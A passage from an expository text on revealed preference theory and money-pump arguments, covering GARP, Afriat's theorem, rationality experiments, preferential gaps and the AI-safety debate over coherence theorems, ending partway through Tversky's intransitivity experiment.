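| 1 | £2 | £1 | £3 | One tea |
| 2 | £3 | £2 | £1 | One coffee |
| 3 | £1 | £3 | £2 | One juice |

She chose tea when she could have had coffee, coffee when she could have had juice, and juice when she could have had tea. No two of these purchases break the weak axiom. On day 2, for example, she could not afford tea, so choosing coffee that day doesn't contradict her choice of tea on day 1. But all three purchases form a cycle, like the car buyer's preferences.

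The *generalised axiom of revealed preference*, or GARP, rules out such cycles. If each bundle in a chain of purchases is revealed preferred to the next, GARP requires that the last bundle not be strictly revealed preferred to the first.

In 1967, the economist Sydney Afriat proved that GARP is all that utility maximisation requires of a finite record of purchases. Suppose the record lists bundles x₁, x₂ and so on, bought at prices p₁, p₂ and so on. In the version given by Echenique (2019), in *New Developments in Revealed Preference Theory*, the following statements are equivalent:

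- Some utility function fits all the purchases and is never satiated, meaning that there is a better bundle as close as we like to any given bundle.
- The purchases satisfy GARP.
- There are numbers V₁, V₂ and so on, and positive numbers λ₁, λ₂ and so on, such that for every pair of purchases j and k, Vⱼ ≤ Vₖ + λₖ(pₖ·xⱼ − pₖ·xₖ).
- Some utility function fits all the purchases, always rises when the chooser gets more of any good, and is concave, which means roughly that extra amounts add less and less.

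In the inequalities, pₖ·xⱼ is what bundle j would have cost at the prices of purchase k. We can think of Vₖ as the utility of bundle k, and of λₖ as the utility of an extra pound at the time of purchase k. If bundle j would have cost less at those prices than the chooser spent on bundle k, the inequality implies that bundle j has lower utility than bundle k.

In the drinks example, the cycle makes the inequalities impossible to satisfy. On day 1 a coffee cost £1 less than the tea she bought, so V(coffee) ≤ V(tea) − λ₁. Similarly, V(juice) ≤ V(coffee) − λ₂ and V(tea) ≤ V(juice) − λ₃. When we add the three inequalities, the utilities cancel and leave 0 ≤ −(λ₁ + λ₂ + λ₃), which is false because all the λs are positive.

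When the inequalities do have a solution, we can use it to build a utility function. Suppose another shopper, facing the same two weeks of prices, buys 8 kilos of rice and 2 of beans in week 1, and 2 kilos of rice and 8 of beans in week 2. Each bundle would have cost £18 in the other week, so neither is revealed preferred to the other. We can set both Vs to 12 and both λs to 1. The general formula, which Krishnamurthy (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization*, gives for any number of purchases, takes the lowest value of Vₖ + λₖ(pₖ·x − pₖ·xₖ) over all the purchases k. For r kilos of rice and b kilos of beans, it becomes

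U(r, b) = the smaller of r + 2b and 2r + b.

The utility of a bundle is then the lower of its two weekly costs. Both purchases score 12, and nothing else she could afford in either week scores more.

This is only one of many functions that fit her purchases. Suppose that in week 3 both foods cost £1 a kilo and the shopper has £10. The function above predicts that she will buy 5 kilos of each. Other functions that fit predict other bundles, but GARP implies that she will buy at least 2 kilos of each. If she bought 9 kilos of rice and 1 of beans, she would be choosing a bundle that would have cost £11 in week 1, when she spent £12 on 8 kilos of rice and 2 of beans. She could have bought the week 1 bundle again in week 3, so the two choices together would violate GARP. The first two weeks' purchases therefore give a prediction about the third week that her choice could prove wrong.

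Afriat's theorem also implies that if any non-satiated utility function fits a finite record of purchases, then a well-behaved concave one does too. As Echenique observes, such a record therefore cannot distinguish the hypothesis that the chooser has a concave utility function from the apparently much weaker hypothesis that the chooser is never satiated.

The theorem applies to any system that responds to constraints in a similar way. Krishnamurthy uses it to test whether an adversary's radar adjusts its behaviour to maximise a utility function. A drone manoeuvres near the radar. The drone's movements take the place of prices, and the radar's responses take the place of purchases. If the responses are consistent with utility maximisation, the drone's operators can estimate a range of possible utility functions and predict how the radar will respond to new manoeuvres, even if they know nothing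 about its circuits.

### Measuring near-misses

GARP is a pass-or-fail test, and a single careless purchase can make a chooser fail it. In 1972, Afriat proposed a measure of how serious the violations are, called the *critical cost efficiency index*. To calculate it, we multiply every budget by the same number e, between 0 and 1. We then count a chosen bundle as revealed preferred to another only if the chooser could have afforded the other with the reduced budget. The index is the largest e for which no violations remain.

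The first shopper had £12 each week, and each week she passed up a bundle that cost £9. If we cut her budgets to £9, she would have no money left over after buying either of those bundles, so her index is 9/12, or 0.75. Suppose she had bought 4.5 kilos of rice and 3 of beans in week 2 instead. This bundle would have cost £10.50 in week 1. Her purchases would still contradict each other, but cutting the budgets by about an eighth would remove the contradiction, because it is enough for her to have no money left over after buying one of the two bundles she passed up. Her index would rise to 0.875.

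### How often a random chooser passes

A system's success in a test is informative only if other kinds of system would probably have failed it. Suppose a third shopper has no preferences and picks a point at random on her budget line, with every point equally likely. In week 1, she buys somewhere between 0 and 12 kilos of rice and spends the rest of her £12 on beans. Her bundle would have cost less than £12 in week 2 only if it contains less than 4 kilos of rice, which has a probability of 1/3. By the same reasoning, the bundle she buys in week 2 would have cost less than £12 in week 1 only if it contains less than 4 kilos of beans, which also has a probability of 1/3. She violates the weak axiom only if both of these things happen, so the probability is

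1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9.

She passes this test eight times out of nine, so an observer who saw only that someone had passed it would have learned very little about whether that person was maximising anything.

The *power* of a test is the probability that it rejects a false hypothesis. Bronars (1987), in *The Power of Nonparametric Tests of Preference Maximization*, measured the power of revealed preference tests by how often they detect consumers who choose at random. He took these consumers from Gary Becker's 1962 argument about average demand. Researchers simulate many random choosers facing the same budgets as the real subjects and calculate the share that violates the axiom. For the two weeks of rice and beans, Bronars's measure is 1/9.

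The power depends heavily on the budgets. If the shopper's income changed but prices didn't, the budget lines would never cross and the power would be zero, because no purchases could break the axiom. More data can also raise the power considerably. Suppose the random shopper faces each set of prices ten times instead of once. She now passes only if she buys at least 4 kilos of the cheaper food in all ten weeks at one set of prices or in all ten at the other. The probability is (2/3)¹⁰, or about 1.7%, for each set of prices. She therefore passes about 3.4% of the time, which gives the test a power of about 97%.

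A test with high power against random choice may not have high power against other kinds of behaviour. Gauthier, Malhotra and Troccoli Moretti (2026), in *A Frequentist Approach to Revealed Preference Analysis*, compare a shopper whose choices on ten grocery trips pass the test to a student who passes a ten-question multiple-choice exam by guessing. They describe a more realistic benchmark by James Andreoni and colleagues, who draw simulated purchases from choices people actually made.

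Gauthier and colleagues try to avoid relying on any particular alternative. They assume that a chooser's purchases change smoothly as prices and income change. If we observe enough purchases at randomly drawn prices, any smooth rule that fits them must be close to the rule she actually follows. If that rule is far from every rule a utility maximiser could follow, no utility-maximising rule will fit the data, and the test will reject the claim that she maximises utility.

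They also ran simulations with four goods to see how many observations a test needs to catch a non-maximiser 90% of the time. When the departure from maximising was small, the test for utility maximisation in general needed a large sample. The test for expected utility needed only a modest one, as we would expect, because expected utility is a more specific claim and so easier to violate. The researchers acknowledge that the theoretical results are hard to apply, because they depend on how smoothly purchases respond to prices, which an experimenter often does not know.

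An ordinary revealed preference test presumes that a consumer is rational until her purchases contradict each other. *Are consumers rational?* (Cherchye, Demuynck and colleagues, 2021) reverses the burden of proof by starting from the hypothesis that she behaves randomly, and rejecting it only if her purchases provide enough evidence that she approximately maximises utility. Under this approach, passing the two-week test would be little evidence that a shopper maximises utility, because random choosers usually pass too.

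### An experiment with 1,182 people

Choi, Kariv and colleagues (2013), in *Who Is (More) Rational?*, tested 1,182 adults from a panel designed to represent the Dutch-speaking population of the Netherlands. Each person saw 25 budget lines on a computer screen. On each line, she divided an investment between two accounts, trading points in one for points in the other at a rate set by the computer. At the end, the computer picked one of her 25 decisions, chose one of the two accounts with equal probability, and paid her €0.25 for each point in that account.

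The computer drew the budget lines at random, so they crossed often and people had many chances to contradict themselves. The average efficiency index was 0.881, so budgets had to shrink by about 12% on average to remove a person's violations. In an earlier laboratory experiment with 93 students and staff at Berkeley, the average was 0.954, even though those subjects faced 50 lines and so had more chances to be inconsistent. Among the Dutch participants, people with higher incomes or more education scored higher, and older people scored lower. The largest gap, between younger and older people, was about 5 percentage points.

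Someone can make very bad decisions and still get a perfect score. Suppose she always puts everything in the first account, even when the second is equally likely to pay out and would give her more points. Her index is 1, because she is maximising the number of points in the first account. According to Echenique, a risk-averse expected utility maximiser would put more money in one account than the other only if that account were cheaper or more likely to pay. GARP doesn't test for this, because it places no limits on what the chooser may want.

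Choi and colleagues therefore ran a stricter test. They gave each person a second set of 25 imaginary decisions, made by swapping the two accounts in each of her real ones, and calculated the index for all 50 together. Since the accounts are equally likely to pay out, swapping them should not matter to her. Suppose she buys 2 points in the first account, where a point costs 1, and 5 points in the second, where a point costs 2. In the swapped decision, she buys 5 points in the first account at a price of 2, and 2 points in the second at a price of 1. These match the first shopper's contradictory purchases of rice and beans. The average score fell from 0.881 to 0.733.

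The researchers also compared the original scores with household wealth. In their main analysis of 517 households, they used the score of the person most involved in the household's finances. A score one standard deviation higher was associated with about 18% more wealth, after adjusting for income, education, age and other characteristics. The estimate changed little when they also controlled for factors such as income in earlier years. They take this as evidence that the experiment measures an ability to make good decisions in many areas of life.

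The correlation suggests that the score measures more than skill at an unfamiliar computer task, but it doesn't show which ability it measures. A careful person might both make consistent choices in the experiment and look after her savings. Choi and colleagues warn that people may be consistent because they use simple rules to cope with a complicated decision. In that case, the preferences revealed by their choices may not be their true preferences.

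### Random choice as a rival explanation

The same difficulty affects experiments that use random choice as the alternative to utility maximisation. Moscati and Tubaro (2009), in *Random behavior and the as-if defense of rational choice theory*, examine experiments that compare the two as explanations of what consumers buy. A later version of the paper, *Becker random behavior and the as-if defense of rational choice theory*, surveys six experiments that use Becker's random consumers in this way. It concludes that the "as if" defence of utility maximisation, which Friedman and Savage used for expected utility, is weak in several senses and has had a bad influence on how economists design experiments.

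Doing better than a random chooser is a low standard for an explanation. The investor who always puts everything in the first account meets it easily, with a perfect efficiency index, without ever having to look at the prices. A fairer test would compare utility maximisation with a definite rule, such as always using the same account or always dividing the points equally. Experimenters could then choose budgets for which the rule and a particular utility function predict different purchases. If the two predict the same purchases on every budget, spending records cannot show which one is correct.

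## Whether avoiding sure losses requires a utility function

Tests of spending detect contradictions in a system's past purchases. Money-pump arguments try to show that some contradictions lead to losses, which would give the system, or whoever designs it, a reason to remove them. A *money pump* is a series of trades, each acceptable to the system, that leaves it with something worse than it could have kept. If every system without a utility function were vulnerable to such losses, we could expect any system that avoids them to look like a maximiser, whatever mechanisms produce its choices.

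### A cycle, trade by trade

Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, imagines an academic in 1955 who has strict preferences among three contracts. Contract A makes her a full professor on $5,000, B an associate professor on $5,500, and C an assistant professor on $6,000. She prefers A to B and B to C, because each time the higher rank is worth a small loss of pay. But she prefers C to A, because the difference in pay is now large. She holds contract A, and the dean offers her three swaps at $20 each:

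| Trade | She gives up | She gets | Total paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | C | $20 |
| 2 | C | B | $40 |
| 3 | B | A | $60 |

Each time, she prefers what she gets by enough to pay $20 for it. After three trades she has her original contract and $60 less, and the dean can offer her the same trades again.

She loses the money because she treats each trade as if it were the last. Suppose instead that she knows all three offers in advance and that the dean charges only for the third. She can then work backwards. She would pay $20 to swap B for A at the third trade, so taking B at the second would leave her with A and $20 poorer. She prefers C to that, so she swaps A for C and stops, having paid nothing.

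Gustafsson answers by changing the offers. The dean first offers to end the negotiation and let her keep A if she pays $20. If she refuses, he offers to swap her A for B, and if she refuses that too, he offers to swap it for C. She would accept C at the last offer, so at the second offer she would be choosing between B and C, and would take B. At the first offer she is therefore choosing between B and A less $20, and she prefers to pay. She could have kept A for free by refusing every offer, but she correctly predicts that she wouldn't refuse them all.

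She might reply that "A less $20" is not the same as "A less $20 when I could have had A for free", and that she likes the second much less. Gustafsson treats two outcomes as different only if a rational person may care about the difference, and he thinks this difference is a sunk cost. Calling her incoherent therefore depends on a judgement about which differences count, as it did with the traveller who paid $150 for a round trip.

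If we accept that judgement, strict preferences must not form a cycle. This is a weaker requirement than Transitivity. Suppose a coffee drinker can't taste the difference between one lump of sugar and two, or between two and three, but can taste the difference between one and three and prefers three. She has only one strict preference, so she has no strict cycle, and the dean's method would not make her pay. But she violates Transitivity, because she ranks one lump at least as high as two, and two at least as high as three, but doesn't rank one at least as high as three. No utility function fits her preferences, because one and two lumps would need the same number, and so would two and three, but three would need a higher number than one.

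### Preferential gaps

Completeness needs a separate argument, even if preferences are only dispositions to choose. A system can lack a strict preference between two options in two ways, which we can tell apart by slightly improving one of the options.

Someone choosing between two pots of $10 is indifferent, and would prefer either pot if it held $1 more. Elliott Thornley, a philosopher who works on AI safety, contrasts this with a choice between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. The chooser may have no preference between them, and may still have none if the egg comes with an extra dollar. She then has a *preferential gap*, a lack of preference that persists when one option improves slightly.

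A gap can show up in her choices. Suppose she sometimes takes the egg rather than the album, and sometimes takes the album rather than the egg with a dollar, but always takes the egg with a dollar rather than the egg alone. No utility function over these three options fits all these choices. If the album is at least as good as the egg with a dollar, it must be better than the egg alone, so she should never choose the egg over the album. Observing only one choice from each pair might not reveal the gap.

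Numbers can still represent incomplete preferences. Nau's *The shape of incomplete preferences* drops Completeness from a standard set of axioms and strengthens one of the others. A set of pairs, each containing a probability function and a utility function, then represents the preferences. The system prefers one option to another if every pair gives the first a higher expected utility. For example, one utility function might give the egg 10 and the album 8, while another gives the egg 8 and the album 10. If adding a dollar to the egg raises its utility by 0.01, the two functions still disagree about which option is better.

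This approach has the odd consequence that a system can prefer a lottery to a prize without preferring any of the lottery's possible results to that prize. Suppose one prize scores 10 on the first function and 0 on the second, another scores 0 and 10, and a third scores 4 on both. The system prefers neither of the first two prizes to the third, but it prefers a coin toss between them to the third, because the toss has an expected utility of 5 on both functions. A principle called Negative Dominance forbids this. *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023) proves that the principle conflicts with Independence when preferences are incomplete over a rich enough range of outcomes, and suggests giving up Independence.

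### The loss that a gap allows

Let A be the egg, A− the egg with a dollar less, and B the album. The system prefers A to A−, but it has a gap between A and B and another between A− and B. It starts with A and knows that it faces up to two choices:

1. Keep A, or give it up and go on to the second choice.
2. Take A− or take B.

The system doesn't prefer A to B, so it may give up A and go on to the second choice. It doesn't prefer B to A− either, so it may then take A−. Because it could have kept A, it has followed a *dominated strategy*, one that is worse than an available alternative in some respect the system cares about and better in none. The academic's cycle compelled her to pay, but this system's preferences only permit the loss, since it could have kept A at the first choice or taken B at the second.

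Thornley proposes a simple policy of never choosing an option strictly worse than one already turned down. After turning down A, the system therefore takes B rather than A−. Since it doesn't prefer A− to B, the policy doesn't make it act against its preferences.

He argues that the policy blocks every money pump for Completeness in the same way, provided that the system has transitive strict preferences, knows in advance which trades are coming, and can work backwards from later choices to earlier ones. Suppose the policy did make such a system act against a preference. For example, the system has given up A for a choice between B and C. The policy rules out B because it is worse than A, but C is worse than B. By transitivity, C is also worse than A, and a system that looked ahead would not have given up A for a choice between two worse options.

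One of Thornley's critics described a system that prefers A to B and B to C but has a gap in its preferences between A and C. It picks C over A, pays a penny to swap C for B, and pays another to swap B for A. Because the system's strict preferences are not transitive, the policy could forbid the last swap only by making it act against its preference for A over B. Thornley replied that a system with foresight would still avoid the loss, because it would see that picking C leads to A less two pence and would choose A at the start. A system without foresight would lose the money, but the fault might then be its lack of knowledge rather than its preferences.

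Gustafsson has a stronger pump, which compels the loss if we assume that options no longer available make no difference to what it is rational to choose. The owner of the egg faces up to four offers:

1. Pay $1 to end the bargaining and keep the egg.
2. Pay $2 to end the bargaining and keep the egg.
3. Swap the egg for the album.
4. Swap the egg for the album and pay $1.

These charges are too small to give her a preference between the egg and the album, so she might accept or refuse the fourth offer. Refusing the third offer could leave her with the album less $1, which is worse than the album, and couldn't lead to anything she prefers to the album. If she is cautious, she therefore accepts the third offer. At the second offer, her choice is then between the egg less $2 and the album, and she might take either. Refusing the first offer could leave her with the egg less $2, and couldn't lead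 to anything she prefers to the egg less $1. So she accepts the first offer, paying $1 to keep an egg she could have kept for nothing by refusing every offer.

Thornley's policy removes the dangers that make her pay. If she has refused to pay $1, she won't pay $2, and if she has refused the album, she won't take the album less $1. Gustafsson concedes that a requirement to follow one's plan, unless one prefers not to, would block his argument. But he objects that it would be hard to say why abandoning the plan at the fourth offer would be irrational, when she can no longer get the album for free and doesn't prefer the egg to the album less $1.

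This is a reasonable objection to the claim that rationality requires such a policy, but a system can follow the policy whether or not rationality requires it. A programmer could write the policy into a trading program, which would then avoid the loss. The program's choices would also depend on its past. Offered A− or B, it would always take B if it had just given up A, but might take either if it had never had A.

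### Petersen's theorems

Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, proves a general version of this reply. Instead of transitivity, he requires only that no cycle contbring in a strict preference, even one otherwise made up of indifferences. The coffee drinker fails this condition because she is indifferent between one lump and two, and between two and three, but strictly prefers three to one. A system meets the condition exactly when some complete and transitive ranking agrees with all its existing preferences.

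Petersen calls a system *unexploitable* if its preferences never compel it to accept a sure loss, and *opportunistic* if they never even permit one. The owner of the egg could be unexploitable without being opportunistic. Petersen proposes a rule, Dynamic Strong Maximality, to get both properties. From the plans it now finds acceptable, the system picks one that was not strictly worse at an earlier point than another plan available then. After giving up A, the system finds both A− and B acceptable. But the plan that ends with A− was worse than keeping A, so the system takes B.

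If there is no uncertainty, a system that meets Petersen's condition is unexploitable even if it considers each choice in isolation. If it looks ahead and follows the rule, it is also opportunistic. The same holds under uncertainty, as long as the probability of an event doesn't depend on what the system plans to do after it. Petersen removes this requirement by combining the rule with backward induction, the method the academic used.

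A system that kept following the rule might gradually come to act as if its preferences were complete. Petersen calls this the "trammelling concern". He describes a mule that cannot compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water, each five metres away in a different direction. Once the mule sets off towards the water, we can predict where it will end up, but this doesn't mean it prefers water to hay. For systems that don't know which choices lie ahead, he proves that the number of mutually incomparable options limits how far repeated choices can fill in the gaps in their preferences, and if no new options appear, repeated choices fill in none of them.

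John Wentworth, an AI safety researcher, objected that the system still acts as if it had complete preferences once it has picked a plan. Petersen replied that it might pick differently if it faced the same choice again. An observer could therefore fit a utility function to a single journey but might find none that fits many journeys. Wentworth and Lorell also argue, in *Why Not Subagents?*, that incomplete preferences do imply a dominated strategy, based on what the parts of such a system would agree to among themselves.

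### Transitivity, Independence and Continuity

Gustafsson's argument for Transitivity depends on Completeness. He turns the coffee drinker's preferences into a strict cycle by adding small charges. Suppose she would pay up to 10 cents to have three lumps instead of one. She then prefers three lumps for 5 cents to one lump for free. Two lumps taste the same to her as three, so she prefers two lumps for 1 cent to three for 5 cents. One lump tastes the same as two, so she prefers one lump for free to two for 1 cent. Her strict preferences now form a cycle, so the dean's method works on her.

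This assumes that even the smallest charge breaks a tie. If some charges are too small to break one, her indifference behaves like a preferential gap, and Gustafsson has to rely on his disputed money pump for Completeness. He also needs Completeness to rule out the system that prefers A to B and B to C but has a gap between A and C.

Suppose someone violates Independence by preferring a sure $1 million to a 1/2 chance of $3 million, but a 1/3 chance of $3 million to a 2/3 chance of $1 million. She holds a ticket that gives her a 2/3 chance of reaching a second stage, where she has a 1/2 chance of $3 million, so her overall chance of $3 million is 1/3. A dealer tells her that if she reaches the second stage, he will offer her a sure $1 million instead. She knows she would accept, so her ticket now amounts to a 2/3 chance of $1 million, which she likes less than the original gamble. She therefore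 pays him a small fee to withdraw the offer, although she could have kept the original gamble for free by turning down the $1 million.

This pump doesn't need Completeness, but it supports only a weak version of Independence, which says that a preference between two options must not reverse when we mix each with the same third option. The representation theorem needs a stronger version, which says that the preference also must not turn into indifference or a preferential gap. Gustafsson's argument for the stronger version relies on Completeness and Transitivity.

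The best-known way to avoid the sure loss is *resolute choice*, which means making a plan and carrying it out even when one would otherwise choose differently. The ticket holder plans to refuse the million, and if she reaches the second stage, she keeps her half chance of $3 million even though she would now prefer the sure million. She pays no fee, and her preferences still violate Independence.

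Gustafsson distinguishes six forms of resolute choice and rejects them all as replies to money-pump arguments. He argues that an agent who acts against her preference at the second stage is irrational at that moment. If she changes her preferences to suit the plan, she gives up the preferences that the argument was meant to show are irrational. If she values sticking to the plan for its own sake, she cares about a past decision that no longer gives her a reason to act. A defender of resolute choice can answer that sticking to the plan gets the agent the ticket without the fee, which she prefers in advance to any result she could reach without a plan. Gustafsson thinks this no longer gives her a reason to stick to the plan at the second stage, because taking the million then serves her ends better.

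The dispute matters less for predicting what a system will do. A system can avoid the fee by obeying Independence or by sticking to its plans, and we can't tell from the pump which it will do. Petersen notes that resolute choice is also the easiest way to guarantee that a system with incomplete preferences avoids dominated strategies.

For Continuity, Gustafsson claims only "almost" a money-pump argument. In his example, someone prefers two candy bars to one but will not accept any risk of sudden death to get the second. He shows that she would pay a fixed sum, such as a cent, to remove any risk of death, however small. This may be extravagant, but she gets a lower risk in return, so it isn't a sure loss.

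### The complete class theorem

The *complete class theorem* does connect avoiding dominated strategies with maximising expected utility. It concerns policies, which specify what a system will do given what it observes. Suppose we know the utility of each policy in every possible state of the world. A policy is undominated if no other policy does better in some states and worse in none. According to the theorem, a policy is undominated if and only if it maximises expected utility for some assignment of positive probabilities to all the states.

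Suppose a walker has three policies, with these utilities:

| Policy | Dry weather | Rain |
|---|---|---|
| No umbrella | 10 | 0 |
| Umbrella | 6 | 6 |
| Thin coat | 7 | 1 |

Neither of the other policies dominates the coat, which is better than the umbrella in dry weather and better than taking nothing in the rain. But tossing a coin to decide between the umbrella and taking nothing has an average utility of 8 in dry weather and 3 in the rain, and this policy dominates the coat. The theorem therefore implies that no probability of rain makes the coat the best choice. We can check this directly, because the coat beats the umbrella only if the probability of dry weather is above 5/6, and beats taking nothing only if it is below 1/4.

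The theorem gives us probabilities but not utilities. We had to put the utilities in the table before we could apply the theorem, which means assuming that the walker's preferences over the results are complete and transitive. If the results were an egg and an album, and the walker's preferences had a gap between them, we couldn't fill in the table.

### The dispute over coherence theorems

Writers on AI safety have often cited "coherence theorems", which supposedly show that a system is liable to follow dominated strategies unless it can be represented as maximising expected utility. Thornley argues that there are no such theorems. Dominated strategies don't appear in the theorems of von Neumann and Morgenstern or of Savage, and the complete class theorem assumes Completeness. Money-pump arguments are meant to justify Completeness, but they are not theorems, because they rest on contestable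 assumptions about how a system handles a series of choices.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had defended the link between optimisation and coherence, replied that combining these results gives a coherence theorem. In his argument, charging a penny for each trade around a cycle enforces Transitivity. If a system has a gap between two goods, an exploiter can swap them in whichever direction helps complete a cycle. The complete class theorem then completes the proof. Thornley answered that the penny trades rule out only strict cycles, and that his own policy blocks the swaps.

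Yudkowsky compared Thornley's exception to a rock, which avoids dominated strategies only because it has no preferences. He asked for a concrete example of a powerful system that is neither dominated nor describable as a maximiser. Thornley replied that a rock can count as indifferent between all options, which would make its preferences complete. His example was a system as powerful as you like, with the preferences over A, A− and B described above. That example refutes the claim that such a theorem exists, but it doesn't show that people who try to build powerful systems are likely to build one like it.

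Other critics accepted the logic but thought Thornley had overstated its importance. One said that any plain-English statement of a theorem leaves out some assumptions, so omitting Completeness was not a serious error. Another said that a system with a single gap in its preferences is almost the same as a maximiser. Thornley replied that a system can have any number of gaps without following dominated strategies, and that one with many gaps may behave very differently from a maximiser.

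Both sides accept the theorem that a system can be represented as maximising expected utility if its preferences are complete and transitive and it never follows a dominated strategy. They disagree about how much this result depends on assuming complete and transitive preferences. That assumption is substantial for systems made of many parts, because a system whose parts rank options differently may have no settled preference between those options.

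### Whether pressure makes systems coherent

Even without a theorem, competition or training might remove preferences that lead to losses. The philosopher Adam Bales considers this possibility for advanced AI. According to Riley Harris's summary, Bales rejects all three premises of the argument he examines, which are that AI will avoid exploitation, that avoiding exploitation means maximising expected utility, and that we can predict what a maximiser will do.

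The second premise fails because a system can violate Continuity without accepting a sure loss. The third fails because any behaviour, even the faulty robot's twitches, fits some utility function. To predict what an AI will do, we would have to know what kind of utility function it is likely to have, and our predictions might depend mostly on that knowledge rather than on the fact that it has one.

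Bales disputes the first premise, arguing that immunity to money pumps has limited benefits and significant drawbacks. It helps only if someone can offer the trades, and it doesn't protect a system from most of the ways in which people exploit one another. For example, a better-informed investor can take money from a system that satisfies every axiom, so its designers might do better to teach it about the stock market. Complete consistency over a detailed description of the world also requires an impractical amount of computation. Company boards face fierce competition and still decide by majority vote, which can produce cyclic preferences. Bales accepts that the pressure to avoid exploitation may push AI systems closer to maximising expected utility, especially in situations they often meet or where someone is likely to take advantage of them.

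Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, defends a pressure of this kind against Shah's point that any behaviour fits some utility function. She replies that coherence can make some behaviour more likely without ruling any out. Whether the pressure applies depends on the system's actual preferences and beliefs, not on whether an observer can find a utility function that fits its behaviour.

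She gives the example of an assistant program that agrees to buy a gym membership for $5 a week. It upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. It now pays $6 and can't attend the morning classes it upgraded for. A utility function could fit this sequence of choices. But suppose the program actually prefers better memberships and prefers to keep its money, and weighs these preferences inconsistently from one comparison to the next. Then it is wasting money, and the program or its makers have a reason to change how it chooses.

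Grace thinks this pressure can work in three ways. A system may reform its own preferences, the people or processes that produce it may make it more coherent, or coherent systems may outcompete incoherent ones. She also expects the resulting preferences to resemble the original ones. A system that is indifferent to buying a red ball at any price between ten and fifteen blue balls is more likely to settle on a price of twelve than to start wanting a peculiar sequence of red and blue balls. If she is right, reform will tend to produce simple utility functions that help predict behaviour, and seldom functions like Shah's.

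She doesn't claim to know how strong the pressure is. People still make the choices that Allais described, after hundreds of thousands of years of biological and cultural evolution. She is also unsure whether an incoherent system should, by its own standards, want to reform, and whether the argument applies to a system that has nothing like preferences inside it.

Grace uses an example of two couples in parked cars to show that internal preferences can matter separately from behaviour. One couple is happy to stay there, while the other couple is stuck because one partner wants to climb a mountain and the other wants to swim in the sea. The couples behave the same way, but only the second has a conflict. In Grace's argument, this sort of conflict and waste creates the pressure to change preferences. A trading program that has preferential gaps and follows Thornley's policy already avoids dominated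 strategies, so it doesn't need to fill the gaps to avoid sure losses.

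## When rules of thumb inside one chooser add up to a utility function

A system can avoid sure losses without having a utility function, so we need to look at how it chooses to find out whether it has one. People often use rules of thumb that don't seem to maximise anything. Some of these rules produce exactly the choices a utility maximiser would make, but others that look just as sensible produce cyclic choices.

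### Choosing by checklist

Suppose a tenant chooses a flat from an agent's list by checking for three features in a fixed order, first being near the station, then having a garden, then having a bath. At each step she crosses out the flats that lack the feature, unless all the remaining flats lack it, in which case she keeps them all.

| Flat | Near station (4) | Garden (2) | Bath (1) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
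| P | Yes | No | No | 4 |
| Q | No | Yes | Yes | 3 |
| R | No | Yes | No | 2 |

She takes P because it is the only flat near the station. If P is already rented, the station and garden questions eliminate nothing, and she takes Q because it has a bath. She would make the same choices if she gave each feature the number of points in the table and took the flat with the highest total. The two methods always agree, because each feature is worth more than all the later features together. For a longer checklist, we keep doubling the points as we work back from the last question.

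Mandler, Manzini and Mariotti (2008), in *A Million Answers to Twenty Questions*, prove that anyone who chooses by checklist maximises a utility function. The checklist can be endless, as long as the chooser needs only finitely many of its questions for any set of options. For endless checklists, their function gives the features, in order, weights of 1/3, 1/9, 1/27 and so on. With weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, all the later features together could tie with an earlier one.

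Checklists can also reproduce the choices of any utility maximiser who sorts options into a finite number of ranks. Suppose a wine drinker sorts wines into eight ranks, with 8 the best. She can ask whether a wine's rank is in the set {5, 6, 7, 8}, then whether it is in {3, 4, 7, 8}, then whether it is in {2, 4, 6, 8}. Each rank gets a different series of answers, and the checklist always selects the highest rank on offer. Every extra question doubles the number of ranks she can separate, so twenty questions can separate 1,048,576 ranks.

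The shortest checklist may be hard to use, because its questions need not correspond to natural features. Mandler and colleagues give the example of a rule for prescribing a certain antibiotic to young children with pneumonia. The doctor withholds it if the child has had a fever for less than two days, withholds it if the child is under three, and otherwise prescribes it. The doctor could replace these steps with the single question of whether a treatment is on a list of all the correct pairings of child and treatment, but the three steps would be easier to remember.

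The psychologists Gerd Gigerenzer and Peter Todd contrasted "fast and frugal" rules of this kind with utility maximisation, which they thought too demanding for real people. Mandler and colleagues reply that checklists are a fast and frugal way to maximise utility. A checklist can include trade-offs through questions such as whether the rent is low for the size of the flat, even though the tenant seems unwilling to make any, since no garden can make up for a long walk to the station. The jobseeker who always put salary before the office, and had no utility function over a continuum of salaries, could not use a checklist, because she would need more questions than a list can hold.

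The tenant never adds up any points, and the totals play no part in how she chooses. But they correctly predict which flat she will take from a new list, so it is useful to describe her as maximising.

The equivalence holds only if the questions stay the same from one set of options to the next. Mandler and colleagues describe a shopper who looks first for cameras on the top shelf, then for those in a certain price range, then for black ones. This shopper could buy different cameras in two shops that stock the same cameras on different shelves. No utility function over cameras would fit both purchases unless it gave the two cameras equal utility.

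### Ignoring small differences

An employer thinks that intelligence matters much more than experience, but knows that test scores are unreliable. She therefore ignores differences of 1 point in intelligence and chooses the more experienced candidate in those cases. If the difference is larger, she chooses the more intelligent candidate. Three people apply:

| Candidate | Intelligence | Experience |
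|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 1 |
| B | 9 | 2 |
| C | 8 | 3 |

A and B are only 1 point apart on intelligence, so the chooser compares their experience and prefers B. The chooser prefers C to B for the same reason. But A scores 2 points higher than C on intelligence, so the chooser prefers A to C, and the preferences form a cycle.

The rule resembles a checklist, except that it depends on the gap between two candidates rather than on each candidate separately. The employer could remove the cycle by asking whether each candidate scores at least 9. A and B would pass and C would fail, so she would rank B first, A second and C third. But the cut-off is arbitrary, and she would now treat a difference between 9 and 8 as decisive while ignoring one between 10 and 9.

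Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, tested whether people really choose in this way. He used five gambles, each of which paid a sum of money if a spinner landed on the black part of a disc:

| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize |
|---|---|---|
| a | 7/24 | $5.00 |
| b | 8/24 | $4.75 |
| c | 9/24 | $4.50 |
| d | 10/24 | $4.25 |
| e | 11/24 | $4.00 |

The cards showed the prize as a number but the chance of winning only as the size of the black area, so small differences in probability were easy to ignore. Tversky expected some people to choose the larger prize when two gambles were next to each other in the table, but the better chance when they were far apart. He screened 18 Harvard undergraduates for this pattern and invited the eight who showed it to five weekly sessions, in which they chose between each pair of gambles 20 times in all.

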